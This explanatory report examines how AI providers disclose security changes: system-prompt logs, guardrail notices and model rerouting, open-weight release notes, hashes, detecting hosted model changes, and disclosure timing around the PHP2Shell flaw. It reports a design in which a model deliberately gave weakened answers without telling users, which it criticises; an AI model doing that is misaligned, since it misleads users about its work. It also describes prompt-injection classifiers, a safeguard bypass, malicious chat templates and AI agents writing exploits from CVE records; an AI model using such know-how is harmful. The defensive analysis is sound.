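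Anthropic has kept a better record. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes it as the only major lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Its archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison rearranged it so that readers can see which lines changed between versions. But the published prompts don't apply to the API, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. A customer worried about prompt injection would particularly want to see those descriptions, since the tools determine what a hidden instruction can make the model do.

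### A log of prompt changes

Under provision 5.2.4-3 of ETSI's standard, developers "should" keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works. They "can" make the log available to operators and end-users who have access to the model. In the standard's terms, keeping the log is recommended and sharing it is optional. Provision 5.1.2-3 requires developers to keep a more general audit trail of how they manage models, datasets and prompts.

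A developer could follow all of this without ever showing the log to a customer. The standard still requires operators to explain security-relevant prompt changes to end-users. Operators that use someone else's system prompt would find this much easier if they had access to the log.

The provision's phrase "other model configuration" probably also covers a classifier's settings, such as how suspicious a document must look before the system blocks it. A useful entry would record when the change took effect, which products it affected, who approved it and why. The version for customers could leave out the employee's name, as well as the text of the new instruction if the exact wording would help attackers.

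An internal log that recorded approvals could have quickly exposed the unauthorised changes at xAI, and a complete public log would have included the instruction behind the July posts. Neither works if employees have to remember to write the entries. The software that puts a new prompt into use should add the entry itself, so that nobody can change the prompt without leaving a record.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the regulator, the EU's AI Office, a report on each model that includes the system prompt and a list of topics the model should refuse. The report doesn't inform users.

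### New refusals and rerouting in 2026

Several companies tightened their guardrails in 2026 because their models had become good enough at finding software flaws to help criminals. Some of these changes were precautions taken at a model's launch and one followed a reported bypass, but they looked much the same to users.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with monitors that looked for signs of hacking and sent suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. In February 2026 a programmer reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that the agent had become much slower during a work session and its answers felt different. According to the logs, GPT-5.2 was responding.

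OpenAI added notices and instructions only after the rerouting began. In *Cyber Safety*, its page about the new checks, it promised messages about rerouting in all versions of Codex within days, starting with a test version of the command-line program. The page also included useful instructions for reporting a mistake and for verifying identity to regain access. One user complained in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum that "your choice is not really your choice". Users might still have disliked the rerouting if OpenAI had notified them on the first day, but they would not have had to search their logs for a fault.

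*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the first version of Fable 5 was designed to give weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this restriction in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. The restriction was not a silent update, because it was public and had been there from the start. But even a user who had read the whole system card couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

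Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard by trying different wordings until one gets through, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower and block fewer innocent users by mistake. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect only about 0.03% of traffic.

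But an innocent user in that 0.03% would have had no reason to appeal or try another model, and might have built something on a deliberately poor answer. Everyone else who got a bad answer would have had to wonder whether it was deliberate. Anthropic called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it would now always send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and do so visibly, and would give API customers a reason for each refusal.

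Anthropic gave users a much better notice of the next change to Fable 5. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its security safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. When it brought the model back on 1 July, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocked a request, the user would see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8. The company also admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

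For a programmer, the most useful part of the notice is Anthropic's admission that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests, because the programmer could now connect an odd refusal with the classifier. Anthropic did not say how many more it would flag. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that users complained on Reddit and elsewhere about filters blocking many software tasks. Such complaints can't show how common the problem was, and a figure from Anthropic would have helped people decide whether to move their work to another model.

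When Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that biology requests now went to a weaker model about 85% less often in Anthropic's tests. It gave examples of questions that should now work, such as interpreting lab results, and of subjects that would still trigger the switch, such as virology. The help page adds that the update reached Anthropic's own products on 6 August and would reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later, so a notice with a single date would have misled customers of those services.

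Companies find it easier to publish a number when a change makes users happy, but users need the number more when a change stops their work than when it makes their work easier.

Google may have given no notice of a stricter filter in the same month. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that after an update around 26 August, users of the Gemini app complained that it refused harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The evidence is weak, since it comes from a blog devoted to criticising AI and relies largely on user reports. The blog also cites a test of the filters, but the test was posted on 9 August, more than two weeks before the update. Still, Google could have settled the matter with one line in the release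 notes stating whether the filters had changed.

OpenAI now tells users about its checks while they are happening. According to its help page for GPT-5.6, users may see a message that a request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time", with an offer to retry on a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling the user. Some older versions of its apps show a more alarming message, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". OpenAI says neither message means it has found a violation of its rules.

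The newer wording is less alarming, but it can mislead because it refers to "this request". OpenAI may run the extra checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many risky ones. A security researcher could ask for a cake recipe and see the message because of the previous day's work. Rewording the recipe question wouldn't help, and the researcher would find the real reason only on the help page.

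OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily cut off an API customer's access to certain models if the customer's traffic looks suspicious enough. Requests will then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If a software company gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, it may lose access for only the user concerned. Without those identifiers, one user's behaviour could stop the product working for everybody. The other users would see a broken assistant and not know that a security rule was responsible unless the software company turned the error code into a message they could understand.

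### What a guardrail notice should contain

Users need a dated notice before or soon after a guardrail changes, and a short message when the guardrail affects one of their requests. Many will read only the message, so it has to make sense to someone who missed the notice.

| | Dated notice | Message when the guardrail acts |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Which guardrail is stricter or looser | That a security check acted on this request |
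| Why | The kind of attack or risk it addresses | The broad category, such as "possible hidden instructions" |
| When and where | Start date for each product and host | Time of the refusal |
| What it affects | Examples of ordinary work it may interrupt | Whether the cause was the request, a file or recent account activity |
| How often | Refusals of harmless requests before and after | Not needed |
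| What happens instead | Refusal, delay or another model | Name of the model that answered |
| Cost | Whether customers pay for blocked requests | Any charge for this request |
| What to do | Safe alternatives and any changes to software | The best alternative for this task |
| How to appeal | Where to write, what to send and when to expect a reply | A link and a reference number |

Anthropic charges API customers for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. The charge applies to blocks by the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers, and is meant to discourage people from repeatedly testing the safeguards. (Distillation here means extracting a model's reasoning, for example to train a competing model.) A company whose automated job is wrongly blocked could pay for the same refusal thousands of times.

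If another model takes over, the notice should also include how long the switch will last. After Fable 5 passes a request to an Opus model, Opus answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and the user decides what to do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same setting for newer models, along with a label on each response that names the model that wrote it.

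An appeal should let a user get a wrong refusal reversed, or at least explained. OpenAI asks customers to send the exact message they saw, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, the request ID if they have it, and a short description of the task. It warns them not to include passwords or confidential data. The list is sensible because it lets the company find the request without the customer sending the whole document.

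Many products offer a feedback button instead of a way to request a review. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down helps it improve its systems but doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on an account. Anthropic uses feedback on wrong refusals to make its classifiers more precise, but doesn't promise the sender an answer. A notice should make clear whether users are sending feedback or requesting a review, so that they don't wait for a reply that may not come.

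Companies also need a deadline for answering appeals. OpenAI tells API customers to contact support if they need their access back "before the 7-day period ends", but gives no deadline for its own reply. A reply that comes after the seven days can't restore access any sooner. A company that can't promise a quick decision could offer a temporary alternative, such as access to an older model.

Both companies also have programmes that give approved professionals more freedom. OpenAI's security programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has separate programmes for security and the life sciences. These suit laboratories and security firms whose legitimate work will keep setting off the filters. They don't help office workers, who shouldn't need special approval for ordinary tasks such as summarising a tenancy agreement.

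The worker's appeal should go to the software company, which can see the document, the refusal and perhaps the developer's reference number. If its own filter caused the problem, the software company can correct it. Otherwise, it can collect similar cases and send them to the developer, which will learn more from fifty rejected tenancy agreements than from one. When either company fixes the problem, the software company should write to everyone who appealed, because people who have found another way to do the job won't think to try again.

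## Release notes for open-weight models

A software company can avoid a provider's unannounced changes, such as a swapped model or a tighter filter, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, but it then doesn't receive fixes automatically either. The model's maker can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so its release note is the only protection it can offer the people running them.

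### Fixing the weights, the template or the software

A downloaded model includes weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Most chat models also come with a chat template, which combines the system prompt, the user's message and any documents into the single text that the model reads, and marks where each one begins. Separate software loads these files and runs the model. A fix can therefore be new weights, a changed template or configuration file, or a patch to the software.

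Meta published new weights in 2025 for Prompt Guard, a small classifier that operators place in front of a chatbot to catch prompt injection and jailbreaks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is the new version's model card, the page that describes a model and its limits. It includes a summary of changes, one of which makes the classifier harder to fool with odd spacing or broken-up words. That names the weakness without teaching anyone to exploit it. The card also gives test results for the old version and for both sizes of the new one:

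| Test | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught in English, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| Separation of attacks from harmless text, several languages (1 is perfect) | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Attacks on agents prevented, at a 3% loss of usefulness | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Time per check | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

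The jump from 21.2% to 97.5% comes from a private test that outsiders can't repeat. The improvement on agents, which Meta measured in a test environment called AgentDojo, is much smaller, and a note that gave only the jailbreak figure would have made the new version look better than it is. The smaller new model also scores below the old one across several languages, so a company with Spanish or Thai customers could upgrade to it and end up with a worse classifier. Meta warns that the small model is weaker than the large one in languages other than English, but readers have to compare the figures themselves to see that it also scores below the version they are replacing.

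The new version also detects a narrower range of text. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident. Meta found this label too broad to be useful and dropped it, so the new classifier flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The hidden line in the supplier's brochure only asks for a recommendation, so the new classifier might miss it. Any program that looks for the old label would need rewriting.

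The change list for Google's Gemma 4 includes an example of a template fix. The security company Palo Alto Networks has a copy of the list, whose newest dated entry is from 20 July 2026. One entry describes a fix to the chat template that includes "input validation". It is unclear from the entry whether this means protection against malicious text or just fewer crashes, so a security team reading the list couldn't tell whether the update was urgent.

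Security fixes sometimes come from someone other than the model's developer. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, a page on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, offers a replacement template for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models that adds checks against prompt injection and turns them on by default. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss from OpenAI might never hear of the template, and anyone who did hear of it would have to decide whether to trust a stranger's work.

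The third kind of fix is made in programs such as SGLang, which runs models on a server. *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template*, by infosecge, describes a flaw in SGLang, CVE-2026-5760, that let a malicious model file run commands on the server. The attack used a chat template, but the fix has to be made in SGLang because correcting one model's template would not protect anyone from the next malicious file.

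### Which of these can get a CVE number

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited, according to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE Criteria*. The SGLang flaw clearly meets this definition, but flaws in model weights usually don't, because weights are numbers that other software loads.

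NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for deciding whether to assign a CVE to a model. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee? Is the problem specific enough to this model for a CVE to help users find and fix it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because every model is open to the same families of attack.

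This argument is persuasive for a general chat model but less so for the first Prompt Guard, which existed only to detect attacks. Its trouble with odd spacing was specific to one release, and users could address it by upgrading to the next. A CVE number would have helped them, but the flaw probably doesn't qualify for one under the CVE rules' advice on imperfect detection methods.

OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, and excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour. Its policy doesn't mention weights, but a gpt-oss release that only improved resistance to jailbreaks would get no number. The CVE Program's AI working group may allow more exceptions to that exclusion. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, reports the group's early view that a prompt injection generally shouldn't qualify if it only gets past a detector,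 but could if it exposes personal data. CVE Program minutes show that the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products by October 2025.

| Fix | Example | What the user has to replace | CVE number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Prompt Guard 2 | The weights and anything built on them | Usually not |
| New template or configuration | Gemma 4 | A small text file, or a whole model file that contains it | Unclear |
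| Software patch | SGLang | The program that runs the model | Yes |

A flaw in a template might meet the definition, because templates can contain conditions and other logic. The Gemma 4 entry has no CVE number. So for most fixes to the model itself, users can't rely on their scanning tools and need the maker's release note.

### How a warning gets lost

Meta's developer page *Prompt Guard* clearly advises migrating to version 2. But many people who depend on an open-weight model never visit its maker's website, because they received the model through several intermediaries.

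Suppose a volunteer compresses a chat model to run on a cheaper computer, using the usual method, quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A hosting company then offers the compressed copy as a service, the software company builds its document assistant on that service, and the office worker uses the assistant. When the maker publishes safer weights, the volunteer has to notice and compress them again, the host has to replace its copy, and the software company has to test the result. If the volunteer has lost interest, the host gets no updated copy from them. The host may be watching the volunteer's page for updates, and the software company may know the model only by the name the host gave it.

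Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* counted more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88% of them in the GGUF format. A GGUF file contains the weights, the tokenizer's settings and the chat template, and the software that runs the model loads the template automatically, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains. GGUF copies of Gemma 4 made before Google fixed the template therefore contain the old one, and Google's fix doesn't change those files.

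Hosts' catalogues can also preserve old advice. Microsoft's catalogue page for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, repeats Meta's original statement that the classifier is typically worth using. A developer relying on that page could install the older model in good faith.

Meta has at least the beginnings of a list of people to warn directly, because users have to give their full name, date of birth and organisation to download Prompt Guard 2 from Hugging Face. The licence also requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name and include a copy of the agreement, but it doesn't require them to pass on security warnings. Requiring a link to Meta's security page would be a small addition, though it would help only those who read the page.

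### Version names and change records

A security team that hears the warning must still work out whether it applies to their copy of the model, which can be hard. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) traced 52,227 language models to only 299 base models, an average of about 175 descendants each. Only 6.64% of the models had a version in their name, and a sample of 384 names contained 148 different naming patterns.

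Even when a model has a version number, it doesn't help users much. In ordinary software, going from 1.1 to 1.2 usually means a smaller change than going from 1 to 2. On Hugging Face, major versions involved an average of 31 changes, compared with 10 for minor versions, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly, so a user can't infer from "v1.2" that an update is a minor repair that is safe to install.

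Files containing weights accounted for 40.87% of the roughly 1.28 million changes in the study, and new version names could explain only 0.66% of those. Ajibode and colleagues conclude that almost all changes to weights go undeclared. That is probably somewhat too strong, because the analysis relies on names, and some of the changes it counts as undeclared may have been explained in a comment. But a user who relied on the model's name would have missed nearly all the changes to weights.

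The same model can also be out of date on one website and current on another. Developers often keep training code on GitHub and publish the finished model on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sites for 325 model families and found that changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little and often stopped on one while continuing on the other. In 2020, an Indonesian language model's Hugging Face page went unchanged for three months while its developer corrected the model's description and code on GitHub.

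The researchers arrived at the 15.82 days by comparing when work happened on GitHub and on Hugging Face. They did not follow individual fixes, so the figure does not measure how long a security fix takes to arrive. They consider their figures a lower bound on the real gap. Some fixes made on one site never reached the other, so a maker that announces a fix on GitHub should say whether the files on Hugging Face already contain it.

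### Using hashes to identify a copy

Cryptographic hashes avoid most of the trouble with names. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. To identify a copy:

1. The maker calculates a hash for each file in a release and publishes the hashes in the release note.
2. The user runs the same function on their own files, with a tool that most operating systems include.
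3. The user compares the strings. If they match, the files are the same. If they differ, the user may have another release, a converted copy, a damaged download or a file that someone has tampered with.

ETSI's standard requires developers to release hashes for the model components they make available to others. Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 doesn't list any. Ideally, developers would also publish the hashes of the old files, so that companies could scan their machines for exact matches to the vulnerable versions. This would partly make up for the missing CVE number.

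A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, not that either is safe. The user also needs to get the hash from the maker, since an attacker who replaces a file on a download site could replace the hash beside it. A digital signature helps because it also shows who published the file.

Hashes are least useful for derivatives. A compressed copy of a vulnerable model has a different hash from the original, although it may have the same weakness. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, can change a model's behaviour without changing the main file's hash. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends combining hashes and signatures with a "model bill of materials", a list of the parts that went into a model. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat similarly suggested that such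 lists for software in general include a standard address for each original source. A company could then search its lists for the affected model even if somebody had renamed it.

A single hash covers everything in a GGUF file, so users can't tell from a mismatch whether the weights or only the template changed. Pillar Security advises companies to compare the template with the maker's original, and warns that high download numbers and a website's security badges don't show that a file is safe.

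### What hosting companies disclose

The software company can't calculate a hash for a model on somebody else's servers, so it depends on what the host discloses. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, Replicate had the strongest system. It identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older versions available. A company can record the hash when it tests a model and request that version later. But an app can also stay on a vulnerable version without anybody noticing, so Replicate's customers still need to hear about security fixes.

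Together AI was the only one of the seven to disclose the numerical precision of the models it runs, or how many bits it uses for each weight. For example, it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose its precision for the same model. Precision can affect a model's answers, so the maker's security test results may not hold for a host's compressed copy.

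On its page for Meta's classifier *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Groq says the model uses its own "TruePoint Numerics", which it says lowers precision only where this doesn't affect accuracy. That may well be true, but a customer can't match the name to a standard format and would have to test whether the classifier still catches as many attacks as Meta reported.

Hosts also differ in how they handle old versions. Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones, which spreads a fix quickly but can change an app's behaviour without its developer doing anything. Amazon Bedrock kept offering one of Cohere's models for about eleven months after Cohere retired it from its own API. A maker's note that a model has been "withdrawn" may therefore be wrong for customers of other hosts.

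### Detecting changes from outside

Customers can monitor a hosted model themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to do this. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some hosts will return the logarithms of the highest ones, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the host processes other customers' requests at the same time, so a single comparison isn't enough. The method deals with this variation in four steps:

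1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this to build up one group of replies from before a possible change and another from after it.
2. Calculate each token's average log probability in each group.
3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average the differences across all tokens. This gives one number, S.
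4. Mix the replies together, split them at random into two new groups and calculate S again. Repeat many times. If random splits rarely produce an S as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

For example, suppose one token's average moves from -0.5 to -0.7 and another's from -1.6 to -2.0. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so S is 0.3. If only three of 1,000 random splits give 0.3 or more, the model or something around it has probably changed. This last step is called a permutation test.

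Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. It could detect changes as small as a single step of further training, but like the alternatives, it had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a light form of training that barely changes the weights. Checking one endpoint (one model at one host) every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods they tested.

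They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months. Since they couldn't know when a real change had happened, they replaced the permutation test with a stricter test that flagged a change only when S was large and far above that endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models.

Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so the elevenfold difference overstates how much more often those models change. It is fairer to compare alarms per year of monitoring. At OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, the alarm went off three times in about 11 endpoint-years, or roughly once every four years per endpoint. At the other seven companies, which mostly host open-weight models, it went off 34 times in about 32 endpoint-years, or roughly once a year per endpoint. The difference is still large, though three events are too few for a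 precise rate. A customer who chooses an open-weight model for its stability may lose that stability if another company runs it.

The method can't show why a model changed. The host might have installed the maker's security fix, compressed the weights to save money, edited a system prompt or bought new hardware. In one case at Chutes, a host, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a harmless change to the tokenizer. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

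The method would also miss some security updates. If a host adds a separate filter that blocks only suspicious documents, the letter "x" will pass through and the model's answer will stay the same. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. For the rest, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, instead compare features of the text, such as its tone and range of vocabulary. This works with any model that writes text, but they generated thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets from each OpenAI model they compared, so it is far less convenient to run every hour.

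An alarm can at least prompt a customer to ask the host about a specific day, but it can't replace a release note, because the customer still won't know whether the model became safer or just cheaper to run.

### What belongs in a security release note

A release note for an open-weight model has to work for people the maker has never met, running copies the maker can't inspect. It should contain:

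- **Affected versions and known derivatives.** List the exact releases, including official compressed versions, and any fine-tuned or converted copies the maker knows about. Say that the list of derivatives is incomplete.
- **The weakness.** Explain what an attacker could achieve and under what conditions, and whether the problem is in the weights, the template or the software.
- **Test results before and after.** Run the same tests on both versions, and report harmless requests blocked as well as attacks stopped. Give the precision, template and software used.
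- **Side effects.** Include lost features, changed labels, slower answers and any languages in which the new version does worse.
- **Hashes.** Publish them for the old and new files, with a separate hash for the template.
- **What to do without upgrading.** Suggest protective measures and explain what risk remains.

Prompt Guard 2's model card covers test results well and side effects reasonably well, but it gives no advice for people who can't upgrade. Some of Meta's most careful users would need that advice. Meta recommends fine-tuning the classifier on examples from one's own application, and a company that did this with the first version has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing before it can switch to the new weights. In the meantime, it could limit the tools its chatbot can use or require a person to approve risky actions.

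The best temporary measure depends on where the weakness is. If it is in the template, users can often replace the template and keep their weights, so the fix is practical even for a company with a heavily customised model. If it is in the software, users can avoid loading model files from unknown sources until they have installed the patch. If it is in the weights, the only direct fix is to retrain or replace the model.

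The maker should also put the warning at the top of the old version's page. Developers on Hugging Face often publish each version on a separate page, so a note only with the new release will mainly reach people who have already found that release. People still using the old version, and volunteers about to make another compressed copy of it, are more likely to return to the page they downloaded it from.

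## How much to reveal, and how soon

Attackers also read release notes, so a company announcing a security update in a release note, advisory or in-app message has to decide how much to explain and whether to do so immediately.

There are good reasons to reveal little about a security update. A notice such as "We have fixed a flaw in how the assistant opens links" narrows an attacker's search from the whole product to one feature, while people who haven't installed the fix are still exposed. An exact description of a filter also shows anyone who wants to get past it what to avoid.

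Critics of secrecy usually argue that it hampers defenders more than attackers. An attacker can often find the weakness by comparing the old and new versions, testing the live service, or making the same discovery as the researcher who reported it. An administrator who hasn't heard of a weakness won't search old logs for signs of it or replace the passwords it exposed.

AI tools have strengthened this reply, because several teams can now search the same code at once. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how the security company Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same serious flaw in PHP, a programming language, on 11 August 2026. The coincidence is less striking because Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI. But within two weeks a third company, Wiz, reported another way to exploit the flaw. A developer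 who receives several reports of the same flaw can't assume that only honest people have found it.

Attackers and users mostly need different information. An attacker wants to know how the weakness works, while an office worker needs to know that a stranger's document could have made the assistant send out private letters, and that disconnecting the mailbox would prevent this. How much the two overlap depends on the kind of fix.

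### A completed fix on the provider's servers

Once a provider has fixed a flaw on its own servers for every customer, a description of the old attack is of little use against that service, as long as the fix holds. Customers still need some of that detail to look for past attacks, so the case for secrecy is weakest here.

A short delay can still make sense, because the repair may be too narrow, as OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak was, or another company's product may have the same weakness and no fix yet. The provider needs time to test variations of the attack and warn the other company, but it can do both after telling customers that their data was at risk. Neither reason would justify the nearly eight weeks that GitHub's users went without a public explanation after the CamoLeak fix.

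### A guardrail that attackers are still testing

Attackers can keep testing a guardrail after an update, so details about it stay useful to them as long as it is in use. Suppose the document assistant's new classifier gives each document a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 70. If the refusal message showed the score, an attacker could see which changes to a document brought it closer to getting through. A message that said only "blocked" would help much less with each attempt, although a patient attacker could still learn something.

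The worker whose tenancy agreement was rejected doesn't need to know the score, so the company can send its guardrail notice immediately without disclosing the threshold.

It is harder to decide which test results to publish. Attackers learn very little from the share of harmless documents that the classifier blocks, so the company can publish that figure. A list of the attacks that still succeed would help them choose where to concentrate. The company could give that list to outside evaluators in confidence so that they can check its claim that the filter works.

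No fixed delay would make the classifier's threshold safe to publish. A company can reasonably withhold the threshold until it replaces the classifier, as long as it doesn't use the same excuse to hide that the classifier exists.

### Software that people have to install

Releasing a fix for installed software largely reveals the weakness, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see from the changed lines where the flaw was. When the code changes are public, as with Anthropic's unannounced sandbox fix, the comparison is easy, so a vague release note hides the weakness mainly from users rather than attackers.

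The Cyber Resilience Act permits delaying details until users have had a chance to update. This will be most useful when the patch itself reveals little about the flaw. That may be true of new weights for an open-weight model, because retraining can alter billions of numbers, and comparing them doesn't readily show which attack the new model resists. An attacker could still put the same questions to both versions and look for different answers, so the delay would keep the flaw secret only temporarily.

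How much time withholding details gives defenders depends on how quickly attackers can turn a patch into an attack. Researchers automated part of this work long before language models. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues compared programs before and after a patch and automatically produced attacks on five Microsoft programs. They warned that because Microsoft sent out updates gradually, someone who received a patch early could attack people still waiting for it.

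Language models have made it cheaper to turn a published flaw into a working attack, and have extended the method to more kinds of software. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah and colleagues gave a system of AI agents the public records of 841 flaws from 2024 and 2025. The agents collected related public material, rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced a working attack for 428 of the flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. This was a laboratory test and doesn't show how soon criminals attack real systems, but it suggests that the price of writing an attack no longer protects people who update late.

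### PHP in October 2026

The PHP emergency of October 2026 is the best recent example of what happens when people learn of a flaw before the fix is released, though PHP isn't an AI system. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that PHP runs about 70% of websites. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

The times below are in UTC. They come from the PHP Foundation, Amazon's account as quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), and Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). Amazon and OffSeq both run decoy servers that record attacks.

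| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw, with no known way to exploit it |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif and OpenAI report how serious it is |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a software supplier, finds the problem independently |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin circulating online |
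| 20 October | PHP announces a security release for the next day |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys record their first suspicious request |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first proof-of-concept attacks of the day |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired copies of PHP |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time for the official fixes and technical details |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq's decoys record a second kind of attempt |
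| 25 October | Researchers find signs of a campaign that took over 25 servers |

Chainguard's discovery supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. Its chief executive says that one of the original researchers told the company something was coming in PHP, and that the company found the problem that same night using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. A hint that named only the product was enough for a skilled team, so even hints call for care. But withholding details protects people only briefly if a team can work them out in one night.

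PHP couldn't have avoided giving a hint. In the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explained that PHP fixes take longer to reach servers than browser updates take to reach users, because hosting companies and distributors have to prepare their own versions. Close to 100 vendors were doing so in confidence. Information shared that widely can leak by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible said they hadn't known of any restrictions.

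How quickly attackers moved depends on which attacks are counted. The first recorded attempt came four days before the patch, and Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. The proof-of-concept attacks appeared about eleven hours after the CVE numbers began circulating, though the leak didn't necessarily prompt them. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release, and the headline of *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the attempts in the millions by the next day.

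Most of those figures count attempts. OffSeq's decoys can't be broken into, so they record only attempts, and Amazon said it was unclear whether the early attacks it saw would have worked on real systems. The first public evidence of a successful attack, on a decoy run by a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, is dated 24 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* sums up the situation after that. But the security company Dream said the campaign it uncovered on 25 October had taken over 25 servers, some in an environment affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, puts the number at 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

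### What PHP's early warning achieved

PHP warned the public on 20 October, once the secret was getting out. Redmond (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that PHP gave the exact time of the release, said it would fix two critical flaws rated 9.2 out of 10, and told everyone to prepare. PHP didn't describe the flaws or name the affected versions. It also reserved the right to release the fixes earlier if details became public or there was evidence of active exploitation.

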